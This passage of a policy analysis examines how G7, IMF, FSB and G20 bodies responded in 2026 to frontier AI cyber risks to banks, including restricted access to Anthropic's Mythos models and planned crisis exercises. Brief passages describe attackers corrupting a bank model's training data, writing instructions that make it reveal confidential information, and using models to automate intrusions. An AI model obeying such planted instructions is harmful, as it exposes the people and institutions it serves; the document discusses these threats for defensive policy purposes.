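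The talks were exploratory. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that country representatives and US officials had discussed the idea but agreed on nothing. Lebanese, Gulf and European commentators still saw significance in it, and Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* presents the formula as a summit compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. That is a fair description of its purpose, but no terms have become public.

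### AI executives at the leaders' table

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the guests at a working lunch on AI on the summit's last day. Kirton counts it as only the second time G7 leaders had met business representatives in a formal summit session, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that AI companies from every G7 member attended, along with one from India. He takes the guest list as a sign that the other members wanted their own AI industries as well as access to American models.

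The executives' presence was useful because the leaders could not settle access to the models among themselves. French President Emmanuel Macron discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and led talks on deploying the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). However, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reports that the participants did not discuss the order itself and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Both accounts could be true if the leaders discussed future access but avoided the dispute that had made access urgent.

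Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders not to hand their responsibilities to laboratories like his, as Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). He wanted democratic governments to make the rules. Anthropic likewise supports a government power to block unsafe models, if it follows a transparent process set by law. Neither position addresses what other G7 governments should do when the United States makes a rule that they have to accept.

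Macron told reporters that he expected progress on access in the coming weeks. In his closing press conference, he described a planned "platform for discussion and cooperation between a number of democracies". Its members would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about the effects on security, according to the transcript (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). He said that this was "exactly what we have agreed upon" and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work.

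This was the host's own account of the discussion, much like a chair's statement. The leaders' growth statement, which contains their passage on frontier AI, does not include such a platform. Macron did not say which democracies would join or whether members would gain access to restricted models. He did say that better regulation should keep these models away from authoritarian regimes, an aim Washington shared. The proposal gave ministers something to negotiate in the autumn, but it did not bind Trump or any other leader.

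### What the leaders signed

The leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, and none is devoted to AI. Macron listed their subjects as geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of children online. The passage on frontier AI is a single paragraph in the growth statement, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), and the last sentence of that paragraph is about quantum technology.

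The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector. Supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies are to take part, and the discussion should also consider productivity and jobs. The leaders asked the Cyber Expert Group to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", as appropriate. They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and the relevant institutions "in existing G7 groups".

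Stargardter writes that the leaders tasked officials with assessing how frontier AI could affect financial stability. That is stronger than the text, under which ministers are to "further discuss" the subject. An assessment would normally end in a finding, whereas ministers can discuss a subject by putting it on an agenda. The text includes no deadline and no requirement for a report.

The request to the Cyber Expert Group closely follows what finance ministers wrote in May, but leaves out their commitment to strengthen their shared capacity to respond. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, had expected concrete measures in time for Evian. The growth statement contains no such measures on AI, although it leaves the ministers' earlier commitments in place.

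Two additions were useful. Technology companies now have a place in the finance ministers' discussions, which helps because the ministers need information that only developers have. The call for dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and other groups could help connect the tracks, which the May texts had left separate. But the leaders did not ask for a joint procedure for serious software flaws.

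The statement does not mention access to restricted models. Its call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions" appears in a passage about energy and other commodities, and no one seems to have applied it to the order that had switched off two AI models five days earlier. Bitter also quotes a pledge by the leaders to share data and impartial evaluations of AI models. Those words do not appear in the growth statement, so finance ministries cannot treat them as part of their mandate.

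Kirton reports that G7 members complied, on average, with 91 per cent of the digital, AI and quantum commitments from the 2025 summit, and that the United States scored 84 per cent. This is somewhat encouraging, but the scores depend heavily on what the leaders promised. Members can fully comply with a promise to hold further discussions without making banks any safer.

### Control and assured access

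The American case for control starts with a difference between software and most other dangerous goods. If a foreign intelligence service gets an hour with a model that finds serious software flaws, it can keep what it learns after the developer closes its account, whereas getting hold of a shipment of chips gives it only those chips. An official who believes safeguards have failed also cannot spend a month consulting six other governments.

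RUSI notes that, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. This supports Washington's concern about diversion. It also weakens the case for concentrating on the newest models, because the attackers combined an ordinary model with their own tools and did not need a restricted one.

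Allies also made security arguments. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that European and American financial systems are interconnected. If a German payment supplier serves banks in New York, withholding Mythos 5 from the supplier could expose those banks too. European governments also wanted to protect energy, water and health networks, which face the same attackers.

Macron added that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. Rozenshtein thought the US government had its own reason to end the dispute quickly, since a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. RUSI expects repeated restrictions to push other countries towards their own models or towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese, and Singapore's national programme already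 builds on one, so a control meant to keep technology from China could win customers for Chinese developers.

Both cases have merit, and one policy can accommodate both. It is reasonable for the United States to keep an emergency power to stop access and for allies to ask for rules on its use. Such rules might let an approved bank finish repairing a flaw it has already found, require Washington to show the evidence to allied testing institutes within a few days, and set a date for reviewing the decision. Under these rules, Lutnick could still have acted on 12 June, but a central bank in Tokyo or Rome would have known how long the interruption might last and whom to ask.

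RUSI compares the US executive order, which relies on a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, which gives the Commission published legal powers to request information from developers and evaluate their models. EU law cannot compel a developer to let European banks use a model, but companies can read the rules before officials apply them.

### Did the trusted partners scheme take shape?

The phrase "trusted partners" remained in use after the summit, mostly in a domestic American sense. It had already appeared in the executive order of 2 June, so people at Evian and in Washington did not always mean the same thing by it.

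| Use of the term | Who qualifies | Who decides | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Organisations that receive a model before its public release | Developers together with US officials | A programme for companies, with unclear rules |
| Evian talks, 15–17 June | Allied countries or companies | Not settled | No published scheme |
| Lutnick's letter, 26 June | US organisations in an annex | The Commerce Department | More than 100 institutions approved for Mythos 5 |

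The American programme became more important during July. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations received the latest models, a decision previously made by Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The voluntary framework was close to completion by the end of the month, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, found it still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted partner programme as highly sought after in corporate America, though its rules were unclear outside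 the administration.

No government appears to have published an equivalent scheme for allied countries. There is no known list of eligible states, application procedure or promise of notice before a suspension. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, the European Commission was again seeking access to Mythos through direct talks with Anthropic. An EU delegation was also in the United States to work out the scope of a separate technology dialogue, which both sides expected to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape the controls so that countries could apply similar standards rather than have them imposed.

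## The IMF, the Financial Stability Board and the G20

Most countries are outside the G7, but their banks use much of the same software as banks in G7 countries. Between June and October 2026, bodies with a wider membership took up the threat from frontier AI. Specialists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has about 190 member countries, published recommendations for national authorities. The chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) then warned the finance ministers of the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes China, India and Brazil as well as the G7 countries. The United States, whose government had the most control over access to restricted models, also set the G20's agenda because it held the presidency in 2026.

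### What the IMF's specialists recommended

Adrian and colleagues' note of June 2026 proposes seven actions for national authorities. It assumes that banks can no longer rely on keeping attackers out. It advises banks to divide their networks so that an intruder who takes over one machine cannot reach the rest, and to practise restoring their services. The note cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders now need an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others. A security team that takes an hour to discuss an alert would be too late, so the note also recommends automated defences. CrowdStrike sells such defences, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but dividing a network is sensible at almost any speed of attack.

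The specialists think supervisors should examine the technology suppliers that many banks share, instead of treating each bank's contracts separately. Supervisors should also add AI-assisted attacks to their regular monitoring of the financial system and check that they and the banks have enough skilled staff. Because banks depend on electricity, telecommunications and cloud services, the note recommends that governments plan for a crisis across all these sectors.

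The recommendations on information sharing mainly concern incidents. Banks should promptly tell supervisors which services have failed, which suppliers they depend on and when they expect to recover. Adrian and colleagues want countries to use the same terms and reporting thresholds, in line with published FSB guidance. Suppose a faulty program stops payments for four hours at one bank in Brazil and another in Japan. If Brazil requires a report after two hours and Japan only after eight, the Japanese supervisor may hear nothing, and neither country will notice the common cause.

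The note's most distinctive points concern countries without access to advanced models. Emerging and developing economies are about as exposed as richer ones to flaws in common software, but they often have fewer security staff, weaker supervision and less access to the best defensive tools. Many of their banks also buy custom-built programs from small vendors that are slow to produce patches. Current AI models are less effective at attacking such programs, which gives these banks some protection, but any flaw an attacker finds may stay unpatched for longer.

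Adrian and colleagues recommend technical assistance, better threat intelligence and rules that a small supervisory authority can enforce. They would direct scarce computing power first to the vendors behind payment and settlement systems, and use frontier AI tools to search those vendors' code for flaws. This priority makes sense because one repaired program can protect every bank that uses it. However, the note does not explain how a country outside Project Glasswing would obtain the tools. The IMF can train supervisors and examine a country's cyber defences in its regular assessments, but it cannot grant access to Mythos. A country still waiting for access can search its vendors' code with publicly available models, and it can divide networks and test backups without AI.

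### How often attackers strike before disclosure

The case for containing attacks rests partly on the zero-day rate, which Adrian and colleagues take from Zerodayclock.com, a website that tracks how quickly attackers use software flaws. The rate is the share of exploited flaws in the public catalogue for which the first confirmed attack came on or before the day the flaw was disclosed.

The reported zero-day rate for 2026 is over 70 per cent. This is the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure, not the share of all flaws that they exploited. If researchers disclose 50,000 flaws in a year and attackers use 1,000 of them, 700 on or before the day of disclosure, the rate is 70 per cent, but those 700 are only 1.4 per cent of all the flaws disclosed. The rate also gives a flaw used against a single company the same weight as one used against a thousand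 banks, and it does not show whether the attackers had help from AI.

Figures for an unfinished year can be too high because slower attacks are not yet counted. Suppose attackers eventually use 100 of the flaws disclosed between January and June. They use 40 by the day of disclosure, 30 more by the end of June and 30 later. The rate calculated at the end of June would be 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent, but the final rate would be 40 per cent. If the website groups flaws by year of disclosure, its figure for 2026 could fall as slower attacks come to light. The rise over several years is therefore better evidence than the latest value.

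A high zero-day rate weakens the case for relying on fast patching. In the earlier example of two banks with a common supplier, Bank A was safer because it installed the patch after three days, while Bank B took 20. If attackers use the flaw a week before anyone discloses it, both banks are exposed for that week, and only internal barriers and good backups can limit the damage. Fast patching still matters after disclosure, because attackers often use a new flaw against a few targets first and against many more once its details are public.

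### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20 set up the FSB in 2009, after the global financial crisis. The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, and the groups of regulators and central bank experts that write standards for particular parts of finance. About 70 other jurisdictions take part in discussions through six regional groups (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The secretariat is in Basel, Switzerland.

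The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that the FSB's decisions are not binding under its charter and create no legal rights or obligations. The FSB relies instead on its members' promises and on peer pressure.

Suppose the members agree that every bank should be able to restore its payment systems from clean backups. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, could turn this into a detailed principle, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions could do the same for exchanges. Each country would then have to write the principle into its own rules and send supervisors to check its banks. Some years later, officials from other countries would review the results, and the FSB would publish them. If a country had done little, its finance minister would have to explain this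 to colleagues but would face no fine.

This pressure often works slowly. In October 2026 the FSB published a peer review of public funding for failing banks, part of a standard dating from 2011. Only four of the 19 jurisdictions it assessed complied fully, and about half had material gaps. A separate FSB report that month attributed uneven progress on post-crisis reforms mainly to national laws, market structures and political capacity. Standards on AI and cybersecurity would face the same obstacles, and the technology would keep changing while governments passed laws.

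Peer review can still reveal weaknesses. According to Adrian and colleagues, the FSB's programme for 2026 included reviews of national cyber resilience frameworks and new principles on the subject. These are more relevant to the danger from Mythos than most of the FSB's other AI work. The AI body proposed in the autumn, modelled on the FSB, would have the same trouble turning agreed standards into national rules.

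### Andrew Bailey's letter

Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB. In May 2026, City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic was to brief FSB members on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. Bailey wrote to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter dated 28 August. The FSB published it on 31 August, when the ministers and governors began a two-day meeting in Asheville, North Carolina.

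Frontier AI was more prominent in this letter than before. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that his two previous letters concentrated on other subjects, including the Middle East conflict and private credit. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across whole markets. He called this the most immediate concern the new models raised for the financial system, and thought it especially serious because so many firms depend on a few technology providers.

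Bailey was also worried about fragile government bond markets and investors who had bought shares with borrowed money, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). In his letter, he included AI among these risks because AI companies' share prices were high and the companies and their cloud providers had invested in each other. He feared that one large shock, or several together, could expose a number of these weaknesses at once.

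A cyberattack could be such a shock. For example, a fund might have €10 million of its own and borrow €40 million to buy €50 million of shares. If an attack on a payment system alarms investors and share prices fall by 10 per cent, the shares are worth €45 million and the fund has only €5 million of its own left. To return to its original ratio of debt to its own money, it has to sell €20 million of shares, which pushes prices down further. If the attack has also closed the exchange, the fund cannot sell and may fail to repay the bank that lent to it, even if the bank's own cyber defences are perfect.

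Bailey told financial institutions, market infrastructures and technology providers to manage vulnerabilities better and to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026). He said they should also be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means reinstalling the operating system, programs and data on empty machines from copies that the attacker could not have altered. In a bare-metal test, a bank assumes it can no longer trust anything on its network, whereas an ordinary backup test may involve restoring one database on a network that still works.

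A recovery plan that works when one bank's systems fail may not work when many banks are hit at once. Suppose 40 banks rent payment software from one supplier, whose engineers can rebuild four banks' systems a day. Each bank plans to be back in service within two days, which is realistic if it is the only victim. If an attack hits all 40, the engineers will have finished only eight by the end of the second day, and the last banks will wait until the tenth. No bank could discover this by testing its own plan alone. Somebody also has to decide which banks the supplier should rebuild first, preferably before an attack.

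His request to governments was less specific. He wanted them to take "appropriate steps" to support the safe release and deployment of AI models around the world. Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that this should "in my view" be a priority, which suggests that he was speaking for himself, as a G7 presidency does in a chair's statement. According to Seers's Reuters report on the letter, he also observed that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. Finance ministers could raise this at home, but in most governments another ministry is responsible for AI law.

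The FSB promised little new work in the letter. In its press release, it said it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise", but it did not set a date or name a follow-up report.

### From Asheville to Bangkok

The Asheville meeting had little visible effect on the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) published work on frontier AI. The FSB's *Reports to the G20* listed no separate report on the subject by late November, and its October announcement of its finished AI guidance does not mention a request from Asheville. Ministers may have discussed the letter in private, or asked for work that the FSB has not yet published.

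On 2 September, the day after the finance meeting ended, the G20's innovation ministers issued a statement urging restraint in new regulation. This does not necessarily conflict with Bailey's letter, because a government could encourage voluntary testing of models or apply existing cybersecurity rules without passing a new law. But if a country considered a law requiring developers to open their models to public testers, its finance ministry could cite Bailey in favour while its technology ministry cited the innovation ministers against. The G20, like the G7, had no joint text to settle the question.

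The American presidency's own requests to the FSB tended to encourage wider use of AI and more efficient rules. One was for principles on modernising financial regulation, which the FSB published for consultation in October and expects to finish in the first half of 2027. John Schindler, the FSB's Secretary General, said in a speech that modernisation done properly is not deregulation. The other request was for the guidance on AI adoption, which FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) describes as a deliverable for the US presidency.

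The FSB had consulted on a draft of this guidance in June and received around 160 responses. It published the final version on 15 October, the day G20 finance ministers met again in Bangkok. The guidance contains 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that use AI. For example, boards should decide how AI fits the firm's strategy, and staff should record where the firm uses AI and supervise that use in proportion to the risk.

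This work mainly helps banks use AI safely. Ministers were alarmed in April by a different problem, which is that an attacker using AI could take down a bank's payment system even if the bank uses no AI itself. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that the FSB had not developed the June draft to address the risks of frontier models, although some of the practices would help. The most useful is the eleventh, which encourages firms to include AI-related cyber scenarios in their tests, share relevant information and use AI tools for defence. The twelfth covers dependence on outside AI suppliers. Schindler described the practices as a flexible toolkit rather than minimum standards, so banks can ignore them without breaking any FSB rule.

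The final text includes a warning, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that some advanced models may make cyberattacks faster and larger. The FSB also told banks to consider the risks of not adopting AI, including a weaker ability to detect attacks.

Bailey wrote to the G20 again before the Bangkok meeting. He warned about government bonds, private credit and AI, and said safe adoption of AI would be very prominent on the FSB's agenda in 2027, according to *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published by Swissinfo. If that agenda covers only how banks use AI, it will be unclear where Bailey's August concern about how developers release it would be addressed.

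Another part of the FSB came closer to his August scenarios. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* is a late-October speech by the chair of the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. It describes a bank that is losing deposits after a severe technology failure and whose records are no longer reliable. Officials must decide whether the bank is failing without knowing how much cash it has. If they wait for reliable figures, its position may worsen, but if they act at once, they may close a bank that could have survived. An FSB committee on failing banks had recently discussed how to respond to such operational incidents.

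The speaker also cited a real case, a Google Cloud failure in London on 20 October. It disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial technology company Revolut without any attack on Revolut itself, and also disrupted services at several other institutions.

### What a wider membership gains and costs

A wider group can see dependencies that its members would miss on their own. Suppose a software company serves two banks in each of the FSB's 24 jurisdictions. No national supervisor would consider the company important, but 48 banks depend on it. If supervisors from all 24 jurisdictions compared lists of suppliers, they would notice this before an attacker did. Supervisors from the G7 countries alone would find only 14 of those banks.

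Countries with less influence over AI developers can also describe their problems through the FSB's regional groups. The group for sub-Saharan Africa met in Lesotho on 23 and 24 October and discussed what AI and quantum computing mean for cybersecurity and financial stability, as well as the region's key messages to the FSB's main decision-making body. The FSB has appointed the governor of the Saudi central bank to advise on how the regional groups could contribute more. A supervisor in Zambia may know better than one in London how long a small vendor takes to produce a patch, and that knowledge would improve international guidance.

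The main drawback is that members can safely share less. In the earlier example of an unpatched flaw, seven public bodies each had a 1 per cent risk of a leak, so the chance of at least one leak was about 7 per cent. With one body in each of 24 jurisdictions, the chance rises to 21 per cent. If the 70 jurisdictions in the regional groups also receive the details, it reaches 61 per cent. These figures apply only if all members are equally careful, and they exclude deliberate misuse. Some FSB members were already reluctant in April to discuss cyber risks openly in a group that includes China, and Anthropic would have had similar reasons for caution in its briefing.

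A larger group also has to accommodate more governments' objections, and losing one powerful member's support can stop its work. In July 2025 the FSB paused further policy work on climate risk amid a US retreat from the subject, according to a Reuters report carried by 106.5 The Buzz. The same could happen to work on the release of AI models if the US government saw it as a step towards regulating American developers.

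However, much of the information exposed countries need is not very secret. The FSB could circulate a common format for incident reports, lessons from past outages, advice on rebuilding systems and early notice of urgent patches. The software's maker and the few agencies helping to fix a flaw could keep its technical details to themselves until the patch is ready.

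## The Cyber Expert Group's AI guidance and crisis exercises

Finance ministers in May 2026 and leaders in June asked the Cyber Expert Group to improve information sharing and identify best practices on frontier AI. The group had published advice and rehearsed a crisis before the leaders met at Evian, but it cannot give orders to banks or AI developers. In October, finance ministers decided that G7 authorities should also rehearse attacks involving frontier AI.

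### The 2025 statement on AI and cybersecurity

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) issued a five-page statement on AI and cybersecurity in September 2025, seven months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The group said banks could use AI defensively to notice unusual network activity, detect fraud and deepfakes, find software flaws and decide which to patch first, summarise incidents for security staff, and monitor suppliers.

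Attackers could use the same technology to write convincing phishing messages, search networks and software for weak points, and create malware that changes to avoid detection. They could also attack a bank's own AI systems, for example by corrupting a model's training data or writing instructions that make it reveal confidential information. Employees could accidentally leak sensitive data through public AI tools.

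The group warned that a cyber incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions. The damage would depend on what they use the AI for and how easily they can replace it. If ten banks used one provider's model to check payments for fraud and the provider failed, banks that had kept their older fraud checks could go back to them. The rest would have to stop payments or let them through unchecked.

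The statement has seven questions for financial institutions, on governance, secure design, data sources, logging, protection against impersonation, incident response plans and staff expertise. The group also suggested that authorities build their own knowledge of AI, encourage good governance at banks, talk to technology firms and academics, and include AI in their existing work on risk.

The group wrote that the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", so a bank that ignores it breaks no rule. The questions are also easy to answer favourably. For example, a bank could say that its response plan accounts for AI-enhanced attacks after adding one paragraph. A supervisor would learn more by asking for the results of the plan's last test.

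### What the models of 2026 changed

The group underestimated how much of an attack AI could soon carry out. In its passage on automated attacks, it expected AI to speed up reconnaissance, when an attacker looks for a way in. Mythos Preview could also write working attacks and sometimes carry out a whole simulated break-in. These abilities were new in 2026, so the group's caution was understandable.

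Its warning about dependence on a few AI providers was also too narrow. It covered only banks that use AI, but a model that finds flaws in common payment software also endangers banks that don't. In June, customers lost access to Anthropic's newest models because of a US government letter, not a cyber incident. The group's advice to consider how easily a bank could replace a provider still applies in that case, since a bank with access to another company's model could keep searching for flaws.

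The seven questions do not cover how quickly a bank can install a large number of patches or whether it can rebuild its systems from clean copies. Both abilities became much more important in 2026. The group warned that weak human oversight may delay the detection of an incident, but waiting for human approval can also cause delay. A bank can deal with this by deciding in advance when an automated system may disconnect a machine and having staff review the disconnection afterwards.

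Much of the rest has held up well. Project Glasswing is a large-scale version of the group's idea of using AI to find flaws before attackers do. The group's advice to talk to technology firms looks even better after April, when many authorities knew little about Mythos beyond what Anthropic had published. The group also anticipated much of Andrew Bailey's August letter to the G20, for example by warning that AI could make attacks easier for cybercriminals, though it misjudged the pace of change.

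The group does not appear to have replaced the 2025 statement. In July, the Bank of Canada (2026) published an account of the group's latest exercise with a list of recent publications, and the statement was the only one on AI. The list did not include the study of AI risks and opportunities that ministers said in May was under way.

### How a cross-border exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, planners invent a crisis instead of attacking a real computer system. They reveal it in stages, through the kinds of messages officials would receive in a real crisis. The officials decide what they would do and whom they would tell. Observers take notes, and everyone then discusses what went wrong.

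The G7 has not published a script for its exercises. A simple one might begin at 9:00, when the Italian central bank learns that two banks cannot send payments. At 9:40, a British supervisor hears that a bank in London has the same problem. At 10:30, a newspaper claims that attackers have deleted customers' records.

The Italian central bank has to decide whether to alert other countries before it knows the cause. The British supervisor may need permission to pass on a bank's confidential report. If both wait, neither will notice that the three banks have the same software supplier. Once the newspaper story appears, the finance ministries also have to agree on what to tell the public. If the Italian ministry denies the story while the British one is still checking it, customers may not believe either of them.

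In such an exercise, authorities would tell each other which services have failed, which suppliers the affected banks share, what they plan to announce and whether central banks will lend. TecnoAndroid's Italian report *G7, esercitazioni anti cyberattacchi per le banche nell’era IA* says these exercises examine who is responsible for each decision, how long it takes to identify the incident, how authorities communicate with firms and when essential services can restart.

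Observers can time how long a warning takes to reach every authority in an exercise. Suppose there are 23, as in the G7's 2024 exercise, and one discovers an attack. If it phones the other 22 in turn, at ten minutes a call, the last will hear after 3 hours and 40 minutes. If it instead phones seven agreed contacts, and each of them then phones up to three others, all will hear within 100 minutes. A group call would be faster still if everyone knew how to join it.

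Even 100 minutes is far longer than intruders usually need to spread through a network. Each bank therefore has to contain an attack itself, while the authorities try to stop it from causing a wider loss of confidence.

The Cyber Expert Group has also written principles for handling cyber incidents collectively. Hedge Fund Law Report's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Issues Principles for Collective Cyber Incident Response* explains that they cover setting up, using, maintaining and testing a joint arrangement. According to Compliance Alliance, the principles leave room for differences between countries and sectors. That flexibility makes exercises more necessary, because two national arrangements can each work well alone but fail to work together.

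### The exercise of May 2026

G7 finance authorities have rehearsed cyber crises for years. BloombergQuint's *G-7 Runs Cyber-Security Exercise as Financial Threats Climb* describes an early exercise that included finance ministers and central bank chiefs, part of a multi-year testing programme. A UK government release, *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024), reports that the Cyber Expert Group held another on 17 April 2024. It assumed a large attack on financial firms and market infrastructures in every G7 jurisdiction, and private companies took part alongside 23 authorities, according to the ECB.

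The group finished its next cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026, the day finance ministers began their meeting in Paris. According to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE) Press Release* (2026), the exercise simulated another large cyberattack across all G7 jurisdictions. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities tested improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication that earlier simulations and workshops had suggested.

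The published account of the exercise does not mention AI in the scenario. Planners had probably done much of their work before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so the exercise is unlikely to have been a rehearsal for an attack using such a model. It may still have helped authorities prepare for one, because they need working contacts whatever tool an attacker uses.

The group also adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often and more regularly, but did not publish a timetable. Frequent exercises are useful because people change jobs and telephone lists go out of date. They matter even more with AI, since attackers' tools changed greatly between the 2024 and 2026 exercises.

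The group also published no results, so outsiders do not know how long the authorities took to alert each other, which of the improvements worked or what still needs fixing. It did not say how many participants took part in 2026 or whether they included banks. The British, American and Canadian officials quoted in the national versions all praised cooperation, but none described a problem that the exercise revealed.

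Some of this secrecy is justified, because it would help an attacker to know which authority is slowest to respond or which payment system would take longest to restore. But authorities can report progress without revealing such details. TecnoAndroid recalls that the ECB tested the cyber resilience of 109 banks in 2024 and examined 28 of them more closely. By June 2026, according to Frank Elderson of the ECB's Supervisory Board, banks had dealt with almost three quarters of the weaknesses found. The public can use that figure to see whether the tests lead to repairs, and it does not help anyone attack a particular bank. The G7 group could similarly publish how many of the problems found in 2024 it had solved by 2026.

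### Which flaws to repair first

In Paris in May, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, called for prompt patching. By July she was also considering what banks should do if they could not patch everything promptly. In an interview reported in Jiji Press' *Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026), she said that financial institutions needed to decide the order in which to fix their systems, because advanced models might find many flaws at once, and that the G7 would discuss common criteria for this.

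Such criteria could take into account the danger to payments and confidence, which the cybersecurity agencies' advice in May left out. Katayama suggested that priorities could include preventing deposit outflows and money laundering, according to Jiji Press. A flaw that lets an attacker change the balances customers see could start a rush to withdraw money, even if it did little technical damage. A flaw in money-laundering controls might not stop a bank from operating, but it could help thieves move stolen funds.

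Banks in different countries would benefit from using the same criteria to decide what to patch first. Suppose a Japanese bank and a German bank exchange payments using the same faulty program, and each has to patch its own copy. The Japanese bank does this in the first week, but the German bank repairs its website first and does not patch the payment program until the sixth. During those five weeks, an attacker could take over the German bank's program and send false payment orders to the Japanese bank. If both banks had patched their payment programs first, they would have closed this route in the first week.

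A bank without access to Mythos could also use the criteria to rank flaws that its suppliers or other researchers have found. Katayama wanted Japan, the United States and Europe to cooperate in case attackers exploited advanced Chinese models. American restrictions on access would do little against such an attack, but repairing flaws in a sensible order would help whichever model the attackers used.

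Publishing very detailed criteria could be dangerous, because attackers would learn which systems banks planned to leave until last, but very broad criteria would let a bank justify almost any order. Supervisors could publish the main categories, such as payments and customer accounts, and discuss the details privately with banks. Each country would still have to adopt the criteria in its own supervision.

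So far this is mainly Katayama's account of what the G7 intended to discuss. Reports of the October finance meeting in Bangkok do not mention agreed criteria. Her own regulator was considering the use of advanced AI models in cyberattack drills at financial institutions. She said the financial industry could do this before other industries.

### The Bangkok decision

G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, during the IMF's annual meetings. Katayama told reporters afterwards that finance deputies had been discussing tabletop exercises on frontier AI and that ministers had approved the idea, according to a Reuters-based report in The Indian Express.

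A Japanese finance ministry official who attended said that G7 finance authorities would design the simulations, and that finance ministries and central banks would take part. Private financial institutions might join, depending on the scenario. The authorities would use the results to check their existing protocols and revise their crisis manuals. In the reported remarks, the official did not say whether the Cyber Expert Group would run the exercises, though it is the obvious choice.

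| Exercise | Scenario | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Large attack on financial firms and market infrastructures across the G7 | 23 financial authorities and private companies |
| May 2026 | Large attack across the G7; no published mention of AI | Finance ministries, central banks, and bank and market supervisors; number not published |
| Approved in October 2026 | Reported options: AI strengthens a cyberattack, or attackers target AI infrastructure | Finance ministries and central banks; banks may join |

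The two possible scenarios come from a person familiar with the discussions. The Financial Times quoted the person, and the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua relayed the report. The person compared the exercises to testing pilots' reactions in a flight simulator.

A case from South Korea could help planners with the first scenario. According to TecnoAndroid, the security company CrowdStrike reported on 7 October that attackers had stolen data from South Korean financial organisations in the preceding weeks. CrowdStrike found traces of AI models and of ARTEX, a tool that automates attacks, alongside traditional methods. But the case involved data theft, so planners would still have to invent most of a scenario in which payments stop in several countries.

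Nobody has publicly explained what "AI infrastructure" means in the second scenario. It might be a data centre that runs models for many banks, or the systems of an AI developer. Either would let authorities prepare for the danger of depending on one provider, which the Cyber Expert Group warned about in 2025. The exercise could also include a sudden government order to switch a model off. A bank halfway through repairing its software with that model would then have to decide whether to continue without it, wait, or send its code to another supplier.

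The joint decision is less certain than the headlines suggested. The French presidency reported only that participants had discussed frontier AI's effect on cyber risk in finance and ways to strengthen collective preparedness. The Italian news agency Radiocor wrote that this confirmed the plan for tabletop exercises only "in part". The clearest evidence of approval is Katayama's statement, which the official from her ministry supported. It is stronger evidence than her earlier reports because she described a decision already taken, rather than proposals that nobody had strongly opposed.

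Officials had not announced a date for the new exercises when EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) appeared on 17 October. No G7 authority appears to have reported holding one by early December.

### What officials can learn from a rehearsal

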